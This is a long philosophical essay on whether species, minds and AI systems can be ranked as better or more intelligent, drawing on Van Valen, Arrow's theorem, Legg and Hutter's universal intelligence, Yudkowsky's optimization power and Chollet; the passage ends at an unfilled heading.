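In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen published evidence that lineages don't become less likely to go extinct over time, though we might expect them to if they kept improving. According to Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*, he used the lifespans of 25,000 taxonomic groups and concluded that extinction rates had stayed constant over very long periods.

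Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the law as

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and λ is the rate of extinction. Half the species are gone after ln 2/λ million years. If λ is 0.14, this takes about five million years, so 1,000 species fall to 500 after five million years and 250 after ten. An old species is therefore just as likely to die out in the next million years as a new one. Solé cites work suggesting that modern mammals are as likely to go extinct as their ancestors were 200 million years ago.

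Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen's remark to Alice in *Through the Looking-Glass* that it takes all the running you can do to keep in the same place. A species' environment consists largely of other species, and when they improve, its own situation gets worse, so it has to keep adapting just to avoid falling behind.

A constant risk of extinction is compatible with Dawkins's kind of progress, and *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010) stresses that Van Valen's idea doesn't rule out improvement. Two chess players who practise together for years may each still win half their games against each other, though either could now beat their former self. Species may likewise improve while their risk of extinction stays constant, so we can't use survival to measure the improvement.

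Like the yeast that lost to its ancestor, a species may keep adapting without getting better overall. Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues tested this in 2007 with water fleas and a bacterium that infects them. They revived both from layers of mud at the bottom of a pond and exposed the fleas to bacteria from the same, earlier and later periods. On average, the bacteria were best at infecting fleas of their own time. If the bacteria had simply been getting better at infecting fleas, those from later layers should have done best against earlier fleas. Solé says the results fit a process in which parasites adapt to whatever type of host is common, which gives rare host types an advantage until they become common too.

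Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, doubt the Red Queen hypothesis that species constantly evolve to keep up with one another. They point to fossil species that changed little, sometimes for millions of years, and argue that most adaptations are adequate rather than finely tuned. They also modelled three species, each of which pushes a trait in the other two either up or down. These six pushes can be arranged in 2⁶ = 64 ways. All three species keep changing in one direction in only 3 of the 64 arrangements, and none of them does in 53. This suggests that endless arms races are rare, although the model treats all arrangements as equally likely and all pushes as equally strong, which may not be true in nature. Solé is more favourable to the Red Queen and cites strong support from fossils of land mammals, but he accepts that climate and geology may matter more over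 long periods.

Vermeij and Roopnarine also reject Van Valen's assumption that species divide up a fixed supply of resources. When species help one another, they can increase the supply, so one lineage can gain without another losing.

### When two regions exchange species

Biological invasions let us compare lineages that evolved apart. Darwin expected species from large regions to beat those from small ones. In 2014, the ecologists Jason Fridley and Dov Sax revisited this idea by studying which regions' species succeed as invaders. Their evolutionary imbalance hypothesis is, roughly, that species from regions where more lineages have competed for longer should tend to be better competitors elsewhere too.

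The Suez Canal has provided a large, unplanned test. Since it opened in 1869, several hundred species have spread from the Red Sea into the Mediterranean, and very few have gone the other way. This difference can be observed without first judging which sea's fish are more impressive. But currents in the canal have helped species move north, and the eastern Mediterranean is warm and had relatively few species, so the newcomers may have established themselves easily.

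A fair test has to allow for how many species get the chance to invade. If 2,000 species from region A reach region B and 40 spread, while 200 go from B to A and 10 spread, A has produced four times as many invaders. But its success rate is 2 per cent, against B's 5 per cent. The test also has to allow for conditions. European weeds arrived in New Zealand along with European farming, so they often competed on ground that suited them.

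Even a fair result might not show what Darwin wanted to show. The ecologist David Tilman called Fridley and Sax's work "a wonderful extension of Darwin's hypothesis" in The New York Times (2014), but cautioned that invading competitors rarely wipe out native species and usually coexist with them. Darwin expected the losers to die out, so most of these contests don't produce a winner in his sense. We can still test whether one region's species establish themselves more often than another's, which Darwin could not do with extinct animals.

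A region with more species is also likely to have a few exceptional competitors, even if its average species is no better than the average elsewhere. If those few do most of the invading, the region wins because of its best members. That may or may not be a good reason to call the region competitively superior, and Darwin's comparison of molluscs and articulates raises the same problem.

### Ranking a bat against a barnacle

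A bat finds insects by listening for echoes, and a barnacle glues itself to a rock and filters food from the water. If we rank them by how closely they resemble humans, the bat ranks far higher, but that human standard would not count any improvement in the barnacle's glue.

Comparing organisms by complexity, control over the environment or resistance to extinction requires only that humans choose the measure. Van Valen proposed another in *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, where he measured fitness by the energy that organisms have available for expansion, because he saw serious disadvantages in counting offspring. We can use measures like these to compare bats with barnacles without treating humans as the standard or preferring either animal. But they don't show that having more energy or more kinds of cell is *better*.

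We can use Dawkins's standard to judge what counts as better because it is based on what each lineage's features are for. Bats can get better at hunting by echo, and barnacles at holding on to rocks, whatever humans think of either. But like the functions of hearts and eyes, the standard doesn't rank different kinds of animal, so we have no reason to expect it to tell us whether a bat's hearing is better than a barnacle's glue.

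Competition can rank different lineages only where they need the same resources. Two species of barnacle may compete for space on the same rock, and one may regularly crowd out the other. A bat and a barnacle compete for almost nothing, so competition gives little basis for ranking them.

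## Ranking minds that differ in many abilities

Unlike a bat and a barnacle, people and computers have many activities in common. Both multiply numbers, play chess and translate French, so we can compare them one task at a time. It is harder to say which is more intelligent when each is better at some tasks.

Kevin Kelly thinks it is a mistake to rank minds on a single scale of intelligence. In his essay for The Technium, he complains that technical people imagine intelligence as if it were loudness, rising from a small animal to a genius to a machine. If they were right, he argues, we could rank parrots, octopuses and gorillas by intelligence, but nobody has evidence for any such order. Zoologists have separate measures for many kinds of thinking. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.

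Kelly accepts that other things are better than humans at particular kinds of thinking. He accepts this about squirrels, which can remember for years where they put several thousand acorns, and about calculators, which are better at arithmetic.

Kelly also predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions but that no single system will be better than us at everything we do. He compares them to the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Two hundred years later, machines as a class beat any person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Since Kelly's prediction could turn out true or false, "better than humans at everything they do" must mean something. This gives "smarter than humans" one clear sense, though Kelly doubts anything will ever fit it.

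His reason is that engineers face trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs but none of them very well, and he expects the same of minds. This is plausible for designs that use the same resources, since a chess-only program will probably beat a general one at chess on the same computer. But a mind could surpass humans at everything without beating the best specialist at anything. Better resources can also improve every ability at once. A modern phone takes better photographs than a cheap 1990 camera and does sums faster than a 1990 calculator.

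### Why a single scale looks arbitrary

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more fully against what they call the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence often assume this model, because a graph of the growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. But the number of possible goals and environments is vast, and they see no non-arbitrary way to sort these into types or decide how much each type should count.

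Using human abilities to set the weights would make the scale human-centred. People can achieve their goals only in a narrow range of places, which excludes the deep sea, the middle of the sky and interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if we put a server running a language model in a desert without power and call it unintelligent, we may be as unfair as a dolphin that blames us for our poor skills in the sea. The human standard also shifts, as it did when mastery of chess stopped seeming like a pinnacle of intellect once machines achieved it.

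Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one underlying capacity produces good performance across the board. If one did, the weights given to different abilities would be less arbitrary, because different tests would all measure that capacity, as different thermometers all measure temperature. Seeing where objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it isn't clear that this is part of the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. If we leave vision out of general intelligence, we lose a large part of human cognition, and if we include it, we have to decide how much weight to give it. IQ tests don't help, because a high score may go with wider abilities in people but not in machines.

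They also warn against judging a system by one bizarre mistake. Researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence. An error that no human would make is likewise weak grounds for placing the classifier far below us on a single scale.

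This is a strong case against a single exact score, but a weaker one against any overall comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make such a comparison themselves when they grant that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". When nearly all reasonable measures agree, we can make the comparison without choosing between them.

### Three minds and three abilities

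Suppose three minds take tests of three abilities, with these results:

| Mind | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Total with equal weights | Total with the third counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 9 | 29 | 38 |

A ranks above B when all the abilities have equal weight, but B ranks above A if the third ability counts double. If the third ability has weight w and the others have weight 1, A's total is 18 + 2w and B's is 10 + 8w, so they tie at w = 4/3. We can't work out from the scores whether the right weight is above or below 4/3, so whoever chooses the weights decides which ranks higher.

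We can rank C first without making that choice. If the weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, C leads A by w₁ + w₂ + 7w₃ and B by 5w₁ + 5w₂ + w₃. Both leads are positive whenever all the weights are. C *dominates* the other two, meaning it is at least as good in every respect considered and better in at least one. People who disagree about how much the third ability matters can therefore still agree that C is ahead.

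But dominance depends on which abilities are on the list. Suppose we add a test of detecting electrical fields, on which A and B score 1 and C scores 0. C then no longer dominates either of them. Even so, if the first three abilities are weighted equally, A catches up with C only if the new ability counts nine times as much as each of the others. C's lead now depends on the weights, but only someone with very unusual priorities would deny that C is ahead.

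Dominance is likely to be rarer the more abilities are compared. If two minds are equally likely to lead on each ability, independently of the others and with no ties, the chance that one of them leads on every ability is 1 in 4 for three abilities, 1 in 512 for ten, and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. Dominance is more common when strength in one ability tends to come with strength in others, so its rarity depends partly on whether Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that abilities often don't align this way.

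A critic can always try to defeat a claim of dominance by finding one ability at which humans still lead. But if overall superiority required dominance, most adults would not be superior to young babies, who can hear differences between foreign speech sounds that most adults miss. Hardly anyone would deny that adults are more capable overall. Dominance is enough to make one mind superior to another on a given list of abilities, but a mind can probably be superior without it.

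### When more of an ability isn't better

Ruth Chang argues that improving something in one respect, without changing the others, doesn't always make it better overall. She suggests that a murder-mystery epilogue might add literary merit of a kind to *Pride and Prejudice* and still make it a worse novel. She also thinks a philosopher can have too much of some raw talent. If she is right, C might not be the better mind even with its higher scores.

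Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the principle Chang rejects, which they call Strong Pareto. One of Chang's examples is a life with so much pleasure that it becomes unbalanced. Hedden and Muñoz imagine a life that scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, and another that scores 100 and 50. They reply that if the second life is worse because it is lopsided, then it is worse in a third respect, balance, and the principle doesn't apply. Similarly, if there is an ideal amount of some talent, a philosopher is better for being close to that amount, not for having more.

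The same distinction applies to minds. A person who can't forget any number plate has more memories than the rest of us, but may think less clearly because of them. A table of raw quantities, such as facts stored or operations per second, therefore doesn't show that one mind dominates another. We first need to know whether more or less of each quantity is better. This is easy to tell for tasks with a condition of success, such as arithmetic.

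Dominance also fails to rank two minds if they can't be compared in some respect. Suppose one mind is better at mathematics, but nothing settles which is better at composing music. Calling the better mathematician superior would mean ignoring the music. Hedden and Muñoz show that ignoring respects in which things can't be compared can make one thing better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first.

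### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Instead of choosing weights, we might rank the minds on each ability and let the majority of abilities decide. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, explains what goes wrong with this, though his subject is overall similarity, not intelligence. In his example, three people differ in how closely they resemble you:

- In one respect, Alfie is most like you, then Bozo, then Coco.
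- In another, the order is Bozo, Coco, Alfie.
- In a third, it is Coco, Alfie, Bozo.

If Alfie, Bozo and Coco were ranked on memory, reasoning and language, Alfie could beat Bozo in two of the three abilities, Bozo could beat Coco in two, and Coco could beat Alfie in two. Majority rule would then make Alfie more intelligent than Bozo, Bozo more intelligent than Coco, and Coco more intelligent than Alfie.

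Other methods have their own faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the preferences of individuals into a social ranking. D’Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", with respects in place of individuals. Suppose we have at least three things to rank and know only their order in each respect. We don't know how far apart they are, or how a gap in one respect compares with a gap in another. Then no method can always produce a complete and transitive overall ranking while meeting four conditions:

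- It works for every possible combination of orders.
- If one thing ranks above another in every respect, it ranks above it overall.
- How two things compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect.
- No single respect always decides the overall result.

A respect is called a dictator if it always decides the overall ranking. *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow* (Kroedel and Huber, 2014) illustrates why we should avoid one. If noses were the dictator for resemblance to Caesar, a man with a more Caesar-like nose than Pompey's would resemble Caesar more than Pompey did overall, however much he differed from Caesar in everything else.

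Morreau concludes that we can't make useful comparisons of overall similarity. Kroedel and Huber think this conclusion is too strong, because we can avoid Arrow's result by measuring more than how things rank in each respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden agree that this is an attractive solution for many adjectives. If the gaps between things are meaningful, and we can compare gaps across respects, weighted sums can satisfy Arrow's four conditions. But infinitely many weights are possible, and the theorem doesn't determine which to use.

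The totals for minds A and B depended on this extra information, because adding the scores treats a point on one test as worth a point on another. If the third test gives us only an order, we can change B's score from 8 to 12 and C's from 9 to 13 without changing that order. With equal weights, B now has 22 points and beats A, which still has 20. C remains ahead because it is first on every test, and it stays first under any relabelling that keeps the order.

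Tests of real minds make the problem harder because they use different kinds of scale. One reaction time can be twice another, but chess ratings measure only differences between players, and a judge who ranks essays may give only an order. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya showing that seemingly plausible rules for combining different kinds of scale are inconsistent.

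Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but it doesn't follow that "smarter than humans" has no meaning. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that comparisons across many dimensions are often vague. On their account, a comparison is determinately true if it holds under every acceptable way of combining the dimensions, and determinately false if it holds under none. If the three abilities in the table are the relevant ones, "C is more intelligent than A" is determinately true, while "A is more intelligent than B" may be neither determinately true nor determinately false. Health also has many dimensions. We may be unable to rank a person with a strong heart and bad joints against one with good joints and a weak heart, but a fit twenty-year-old is clearly healthier than a patient in intensive care.

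### Is "intelligent" a word of praise?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call someone "generous", for example, is to say that they give freely and to suggest that this is good. In their view, anyone who judges how intelligent a behaviour is must also judge how desirable it is. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, compare intelligence to health and well-being, and criticise attempts at a "universal" measure, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, for treating a question about values as a purely technical one.

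In their 2024 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find such choices in several definitions of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it by the ability to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which gives priority to work that earns money. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed requiring a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while other tests leave out physical tasks. In 2023, two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of general intelligence, though they admitted that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that this argument ranks those abilities below translation and writing code without explaining why.

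Suppose we weight the abilities in the table by what employers pay for them. If employers pay twice as much for the third ability as for each of the others, B scores higher than A. If they start paying the same for every ability, A scores higher than B, though neither mind has changed. This supports a limited version of premise 3. When two minds are better at different things, what people value can help determine which one counts as more intelligent.

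This argument doesn't support the premise for single abilities, or for a mind that ranks first in every ability on the list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to state the values in a definition openly and to involve more of the people AI affects in choosing them. They don't treat the presence of values as a flaw. A machine could still rank first by a standard that people chose this way.

A defender who dislikes the praise in "intelligent" can list the abilities instead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would answer that someone still has to choose the list, and they show that even definitions meant to be neutral tend to favour tasks that people value. But this choice determines only which abilities we compare, not which mind is better at each one, just as astronomers' choice to compare planets by mass doesn't determine which planet has more of it.

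### Domains of interest to whom?

I. J. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids the problem of how to weight different abilities by requiring the machine to far surpass the best person at each intellectual activity. This is a very demanding standard. Suppose one person scores 9 and 3 on two tests and another scores 3 and 9. A machine that scores 8 on both has a higher total than either person, but doesn't meet Good's standard. We also need to know what counts as an intellectual activity. Proving theorems clearly does, but comforting a friend may not.

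Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a mind to greatly outperform humans only in "virtually all domains of interest", so a machine could qualify even if humans were still better at one obscure skill. But leading in virtually all domains isn't always transitive. Morreau's example extends to a hundred minds and a hundred domains, with each mind ahead of the next in ninety-nine domains and the last ahead of the first in ninety-nine. Such a cycle could prevent us from ranking superintelligences against each other, but we could still compare each of them with humans, which is all the definition requires.

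The phrase "of interest" leaves open whose interest counts. If it means human interests, superintelligence is superiority by a human-valued measure. A critic who accepts premise 3 can hardly call that empty, since the premise allows exactly this kind of superiority. Oddly, though, on this reading, if people lost interest in chess because machines always win, chess would stop counting towards the machines' superiority, even if they played as well as before.

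If the machine's own interests determined which domains count, the standard would be far too easy to meet, because a system that cared only about factoring large numbers could qualify by factoring them. A third possibility is that the relevant domains depend on the question someone is asking. A person who wants to know whether machines could take control from humans would look at science, strategy and persuasion, and would include persuasion even if she wished nobody were good at it. On this reading, humans choose the domains but don't have to value ability in them.

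Bostrom applies "better" even to things people don't care about. In a passage Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he notes that bats interpret sonar signals better than we do.

### Self-improving machines and chimpanzees

Good used his definition to predict an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Kelly's objection seems to undermine this prediction, since he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that could grow in this way.

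In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers offered a way around this problem. He held that the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with other capacities we care about. Skill at designing AI systems is an obvious candidate. If each system can build a successor with more of this skill, the skill can keep growing even without a scale of overall intelligence.

Whether skill at design grows explosively depends on how much each system improves on the last. If each is 10 per cent better than its predecessor, the twentieth successor is nearly seven times as good as the original. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, the skill never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. How the gains change is a question about engineering, and we can't answer it by counting the dimensions of intelligence.

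The required correlation is easier to dispute. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give reasons to doubt that a machine's skill at one thing is good evidence of its skill at others, so a machine that excels at designing AI systems might be poor at medicine or diplomacy. But a good designer could build a system that was good at medicine. Abilities with no common source might then rise together because the designer improved them all.

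In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Kelly that intelligence isn't a single quantity. They reply that humans still "blow chimpanzees out of the water". Human intelligence has many limits, but it was enough to get people to the moon. They say a similar gap could open between machines and us.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees is a good answer to anyone who thinks that minds with many different abilities can't differ greatly overall. It doesn't show that humans are better at everything, since a chimpanzee is probably better than most people at choosing a route through the treetops. The comparison also depends on what we count as one mind. Much of our lead comes from working in large groups and learning from earlier generations. No one could have reached the moon alone, and a person left by themselves in a chimpanzee's forest might soon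 go hungry. Bostrom considers machines that match the combined intellect of all humanity, a far harder standard than outdoing one person.

People can plan a road through a forest, clear the trees and move the chimpanzees to a reserve, while chimpanzees have no comparable power over people. That difference affects the chimpanzees whatever either species values, even if a critic may still ask, as with the chemistry prizes, why moon landings should count for more than climbing.

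## Success by the agent's own goals

We can judge each agent by how well it gets what *it* wants, which avoids the question of why moon landings should count. An agent can get closer to its goal or further from it, so the goal defines what counts as doing better, whether or not any human approves of that goal.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure this kind of success. What he calls optimization power depends on how small a target the agent hits. To calculate it, we count the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ordering, as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of possible outcomes. This gives the chance that a random pick would do as well. We can then express that chance in bits:

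optimization power = log₂(possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a room has ten lamps, each either on or off, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. An agent wants the first eight lamps on and doesn't care about the other two. It turns on the first eight and leaves the last two off. Only four outcomes are this good by its ordering, because the last two lamps have four possible settings. Since 1,024/4 = 256 = 2⁸, the agent scores 8 bits.

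A woman across the street cares only about the tenth lamp, which shines into her bedroom. It is off, so she is satisfied, but 512 of the 1,024 outcomes would have satisfied her equally, so the same result scores only 1 bit by her ordering. If she judged the agent by her own wishes, she would have little reason to think the result was due to more than chance.

The agent would still score 8 bits if every human hated lit lamps. A second agent that wanted the same thing but left the third lamp off would score 0, because all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good as a failure. The first agent is therefore better at getting the lamps the way both agents want them. Premise 3, which makes superiority depend on what humans value, doesn't fit this case.

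Yudkowsky doesn't intend a high score as praise, and he warns that some powerful minds would steer the future towards outcomes that aren't good. He distinguishes optimization power from intelligence, which he calls efficient optimization and suggests measuring by dividing optimization power by the resources used. A reader of his essay pointed out that if we ignored resources, the best method would usually be to try every possibility. Evolution has produced butterflies, which we can't yet build, but Yudkowsky considers it stupid by human standards because it uses far more time and material than engineers do.

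### Scoring an agent on many goals at once

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that didn't depend on any one goal. In their model, an agent repeatedly receives an observation and a reward from its environment, and then acts. The environment might be chess or a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. Each environment has its own rule for giving rewards, which the agent has to discover. An agent that does well in many environments can therefore achieve many different goals.

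There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward there, between 0 and 1. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short description.

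Legg and Hutter defend this weighting by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, which suggests we already regard a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to connect intelligence with decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

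The formula doesn't measure agents against human performance. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can't do anything else. A crude program that repeats whichever actions have brought reward before scores higher. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. They suggest that some learning programs might score close to us, or even higher, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from our own senses.

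Universal intelligence doesn't quite measure success by an agent's *own* goals, because the rewards come from the environment. Legg and Hutter accept that this is artificial, since the universe doesn't assign rewards to particular agents. In humans, the brain produces the reward signal, as when we feel pain after touching something hot. But if they let the agent control its own rewards, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

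### Why the reference machine matters

Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, K is 1 for the first environment and 3 for the second, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent X's expected reward is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second, while agent Y's is 0.3 and 1.0. X's score is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.325. On another machine, K is 3 for the first environment and 1 for the second.

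| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score when K is 1 and 3 | Score when K is 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.325 | 0.175 |
| Y | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.275 | 0.5375 |

X scores higher than Y on the first machine but lower on the second, though neither agent has changed. X scores higher only if the first environment's program is at least two bits shorter than the second's.

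A program can be short on one machine and long on another. Any of these machines can run another's programs through a translator, so changing the machine can add at most the translator's length to K. This limits the effect, but even a ten-bit translator can allow a weight to change by a factor of 1,024.

Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric", but they acknowledge that a different reference machine can change how agents compare. They expected this to make little difference to highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

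In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter had helped create the measure and had also defined AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it uses. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI can score close to zero on a different machine, and that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some machine.

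For example, suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 forever if it takes one first action, and 0 forever if it takes the other. If we choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, any agent that happens to take the right first action scores above 0.999, and any agent that takes the wrong one scores below 0.001, however well it does elsewhere.

Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". They agree that their machines are unnatural, but excluding such machines would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and one we trust, but someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

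An agent that dominated another across all computable environments would score higher on every reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such agent exists. If two agents ever behave differently, some environment brings them to the point where they first differ, then rewards one agent forever for its choice and never rewards the other. This holds even when one agent is brilliant and the other does nothing.

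This strengthens premise 2, since someone has to choose the reference machine, but it doesn't establish premise 3. A mathematician could choose a machine for its simplicity without valuing success in any of the environments it favours.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates why a high average over all computable environments may be a poor guide to performance on Earth. You wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of our world. Most passengers would prefer Google's driving system, even though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

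### Chollet's case for human-relevant tasks

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a useful measure must focus on tasks relevant to humans. He starts from the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. Any rule for guessing the third toss from the first two is right for exactly four of them, so no rule is better than another unless some sequences count for more.

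Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they give environments unequal weights. Chollet agrees that the problems we meet in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems, but he thinks human intelligence suits only a small part of the problems in our universe. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, for instance, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. They are also good at fitting flat shapes together, worse with solid ones, and almost helpless in four dimensions. Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well often swim well too, but even the fittest athlete couldn't survive on the surface of Venus.

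François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Winning at chess doesn't show intelligence in this sense, because programmers can produce that skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Two students who get the same mark may differ greatly in ability if one has practised for an hour and the other for a year.

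To compare systems this way, we still have to decide which skills to test. Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective", and thinks we wouldn't recognise a system as intelligent if its range didn't overlap with ours. He concludes that a human-centred frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Chollet accepts that machines could surpass us, although his view sounds like the critic's. He sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is the maximum, and says that a system which learned more efficiently than we do, or across a wider range of tasks, would have intelligence beyond ours. He also accepts that minds very different from ours could exist and have value. But he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess at present. That limits what we can test, but it doesn't imply that a system can be better than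 us only if we value it. Once we have chosen the tasks, our wishes don't determine which system learns them faster.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) presents Chollet's definition of intelligence as one that isn't human-centred. The general idea of learning efficiently doesn't mention any human skill, but the tasks Chollet recommends for measuring it are human-centred. His benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), uses visual puzzles that rely on knowledge close to what humans have from birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

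We might not have to decide which definition is correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a precise one, the new concept is more or less satisfactory, not right or wrong. Zoologists, for example, found it more useful to define "fish" so that it excludes whales. Universal intelligence may likewise suit theorists who study the limits of learning, while Chollet's definition may suit people who design tests.

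### Human marks on a universal scale

Genewein and colleagues treat universal intelligence as a continuous scale with AIXI at the top, and use human performance to mark where human-level AI (AGI) and superintelligence (ASI) begin. They use the scale mainly to support the idea that intelligence can keep increasing beyond the human level. They don't use the measure literally, because no computer can calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that this also makes the measure hard to turn into a practical test.

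Combining the two kinds of measure is reasonable in principle. Someone could mark human body temperature on a thermometer without making heat depend on humans. Similarly, we can use human performance to set the mark for superintelligence without using it to determine which of two machines scores higher.

The comparison is imperfect, because any two working thermometers will show the same cup of tea as hotter when the difference is large, but which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend entirely on the choice of reference machine. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant, but accept that it may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from "interesting sources" and training a system on it. This brings human interests back in, since people will presumably decide which sources are interesting.

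Their working definition of ASI also depends on human interests, since it requires superhuman ability in virtually all tasks and domains "of human interest and activity".

They also consider a definition on which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to its performance. Unlike their working definition, this one doesn't require imagining a group of experts. They prefer the working definition, partly because the alternative could be much harder to meet, and partly because the alternative might lead readers to think that such a system would make humans obsolete. They think people would still have to use the system to produce results that people find worthwhile.

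### Choosing the probabilities

Optimization power also depends on the weights we assign to outcomes, which represent how likely each would be without the agent. With the lamps, we treated all 1,024 outcomes as equally likely. But suppose that on one evening in four, chosen at random, a faulty timer turns on the first eight lamps and leaves them on. An agent that wants those lamps on then deserves less credit when they are on, because this would often happen anyway.

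The choice of probabilities can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent P wants the first eight lamps on, and on another evening agent Q wants the last six off, and both succeed. If we ignore the timer and treat all outcomes as equally likely, P scores 8 bits and Q scores 6, because Q had 16 acceptable outcomes. If we allow for the timer and treat the lamps as random on other evenings, P scores about 2 bits and Q about 6.4.

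The ranking can't reverse in this way if the agents have the same goals. If P's outcome is better than Q's by their shared ordering, every outcome at least as good as P's is also at least as good as Q's. So the chance of doing at least as well as P can't be greater than the chance of doing at least as well as Q, whatever probabilities we choose. Different probabilities might change the size of P's lead or eliminate it, but they can't put Q ahead. The objection therefore applies mainly to comparisons between agents with different goals.

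Even then, some choices are better than others. To measure an agent's contribution, we should compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which is a good reason to allow for the timer. But we still have to decide whether "without it" means an empty room or, say, someone flipping switches at random, and how much of the agent's equipment to take away. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but probably only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this is partly why he speaks of "optimization processes", since building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science. These decisions affect the score, but we can make them without valuing lit lamps.

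### Does the agent have goals, or do we supply them?

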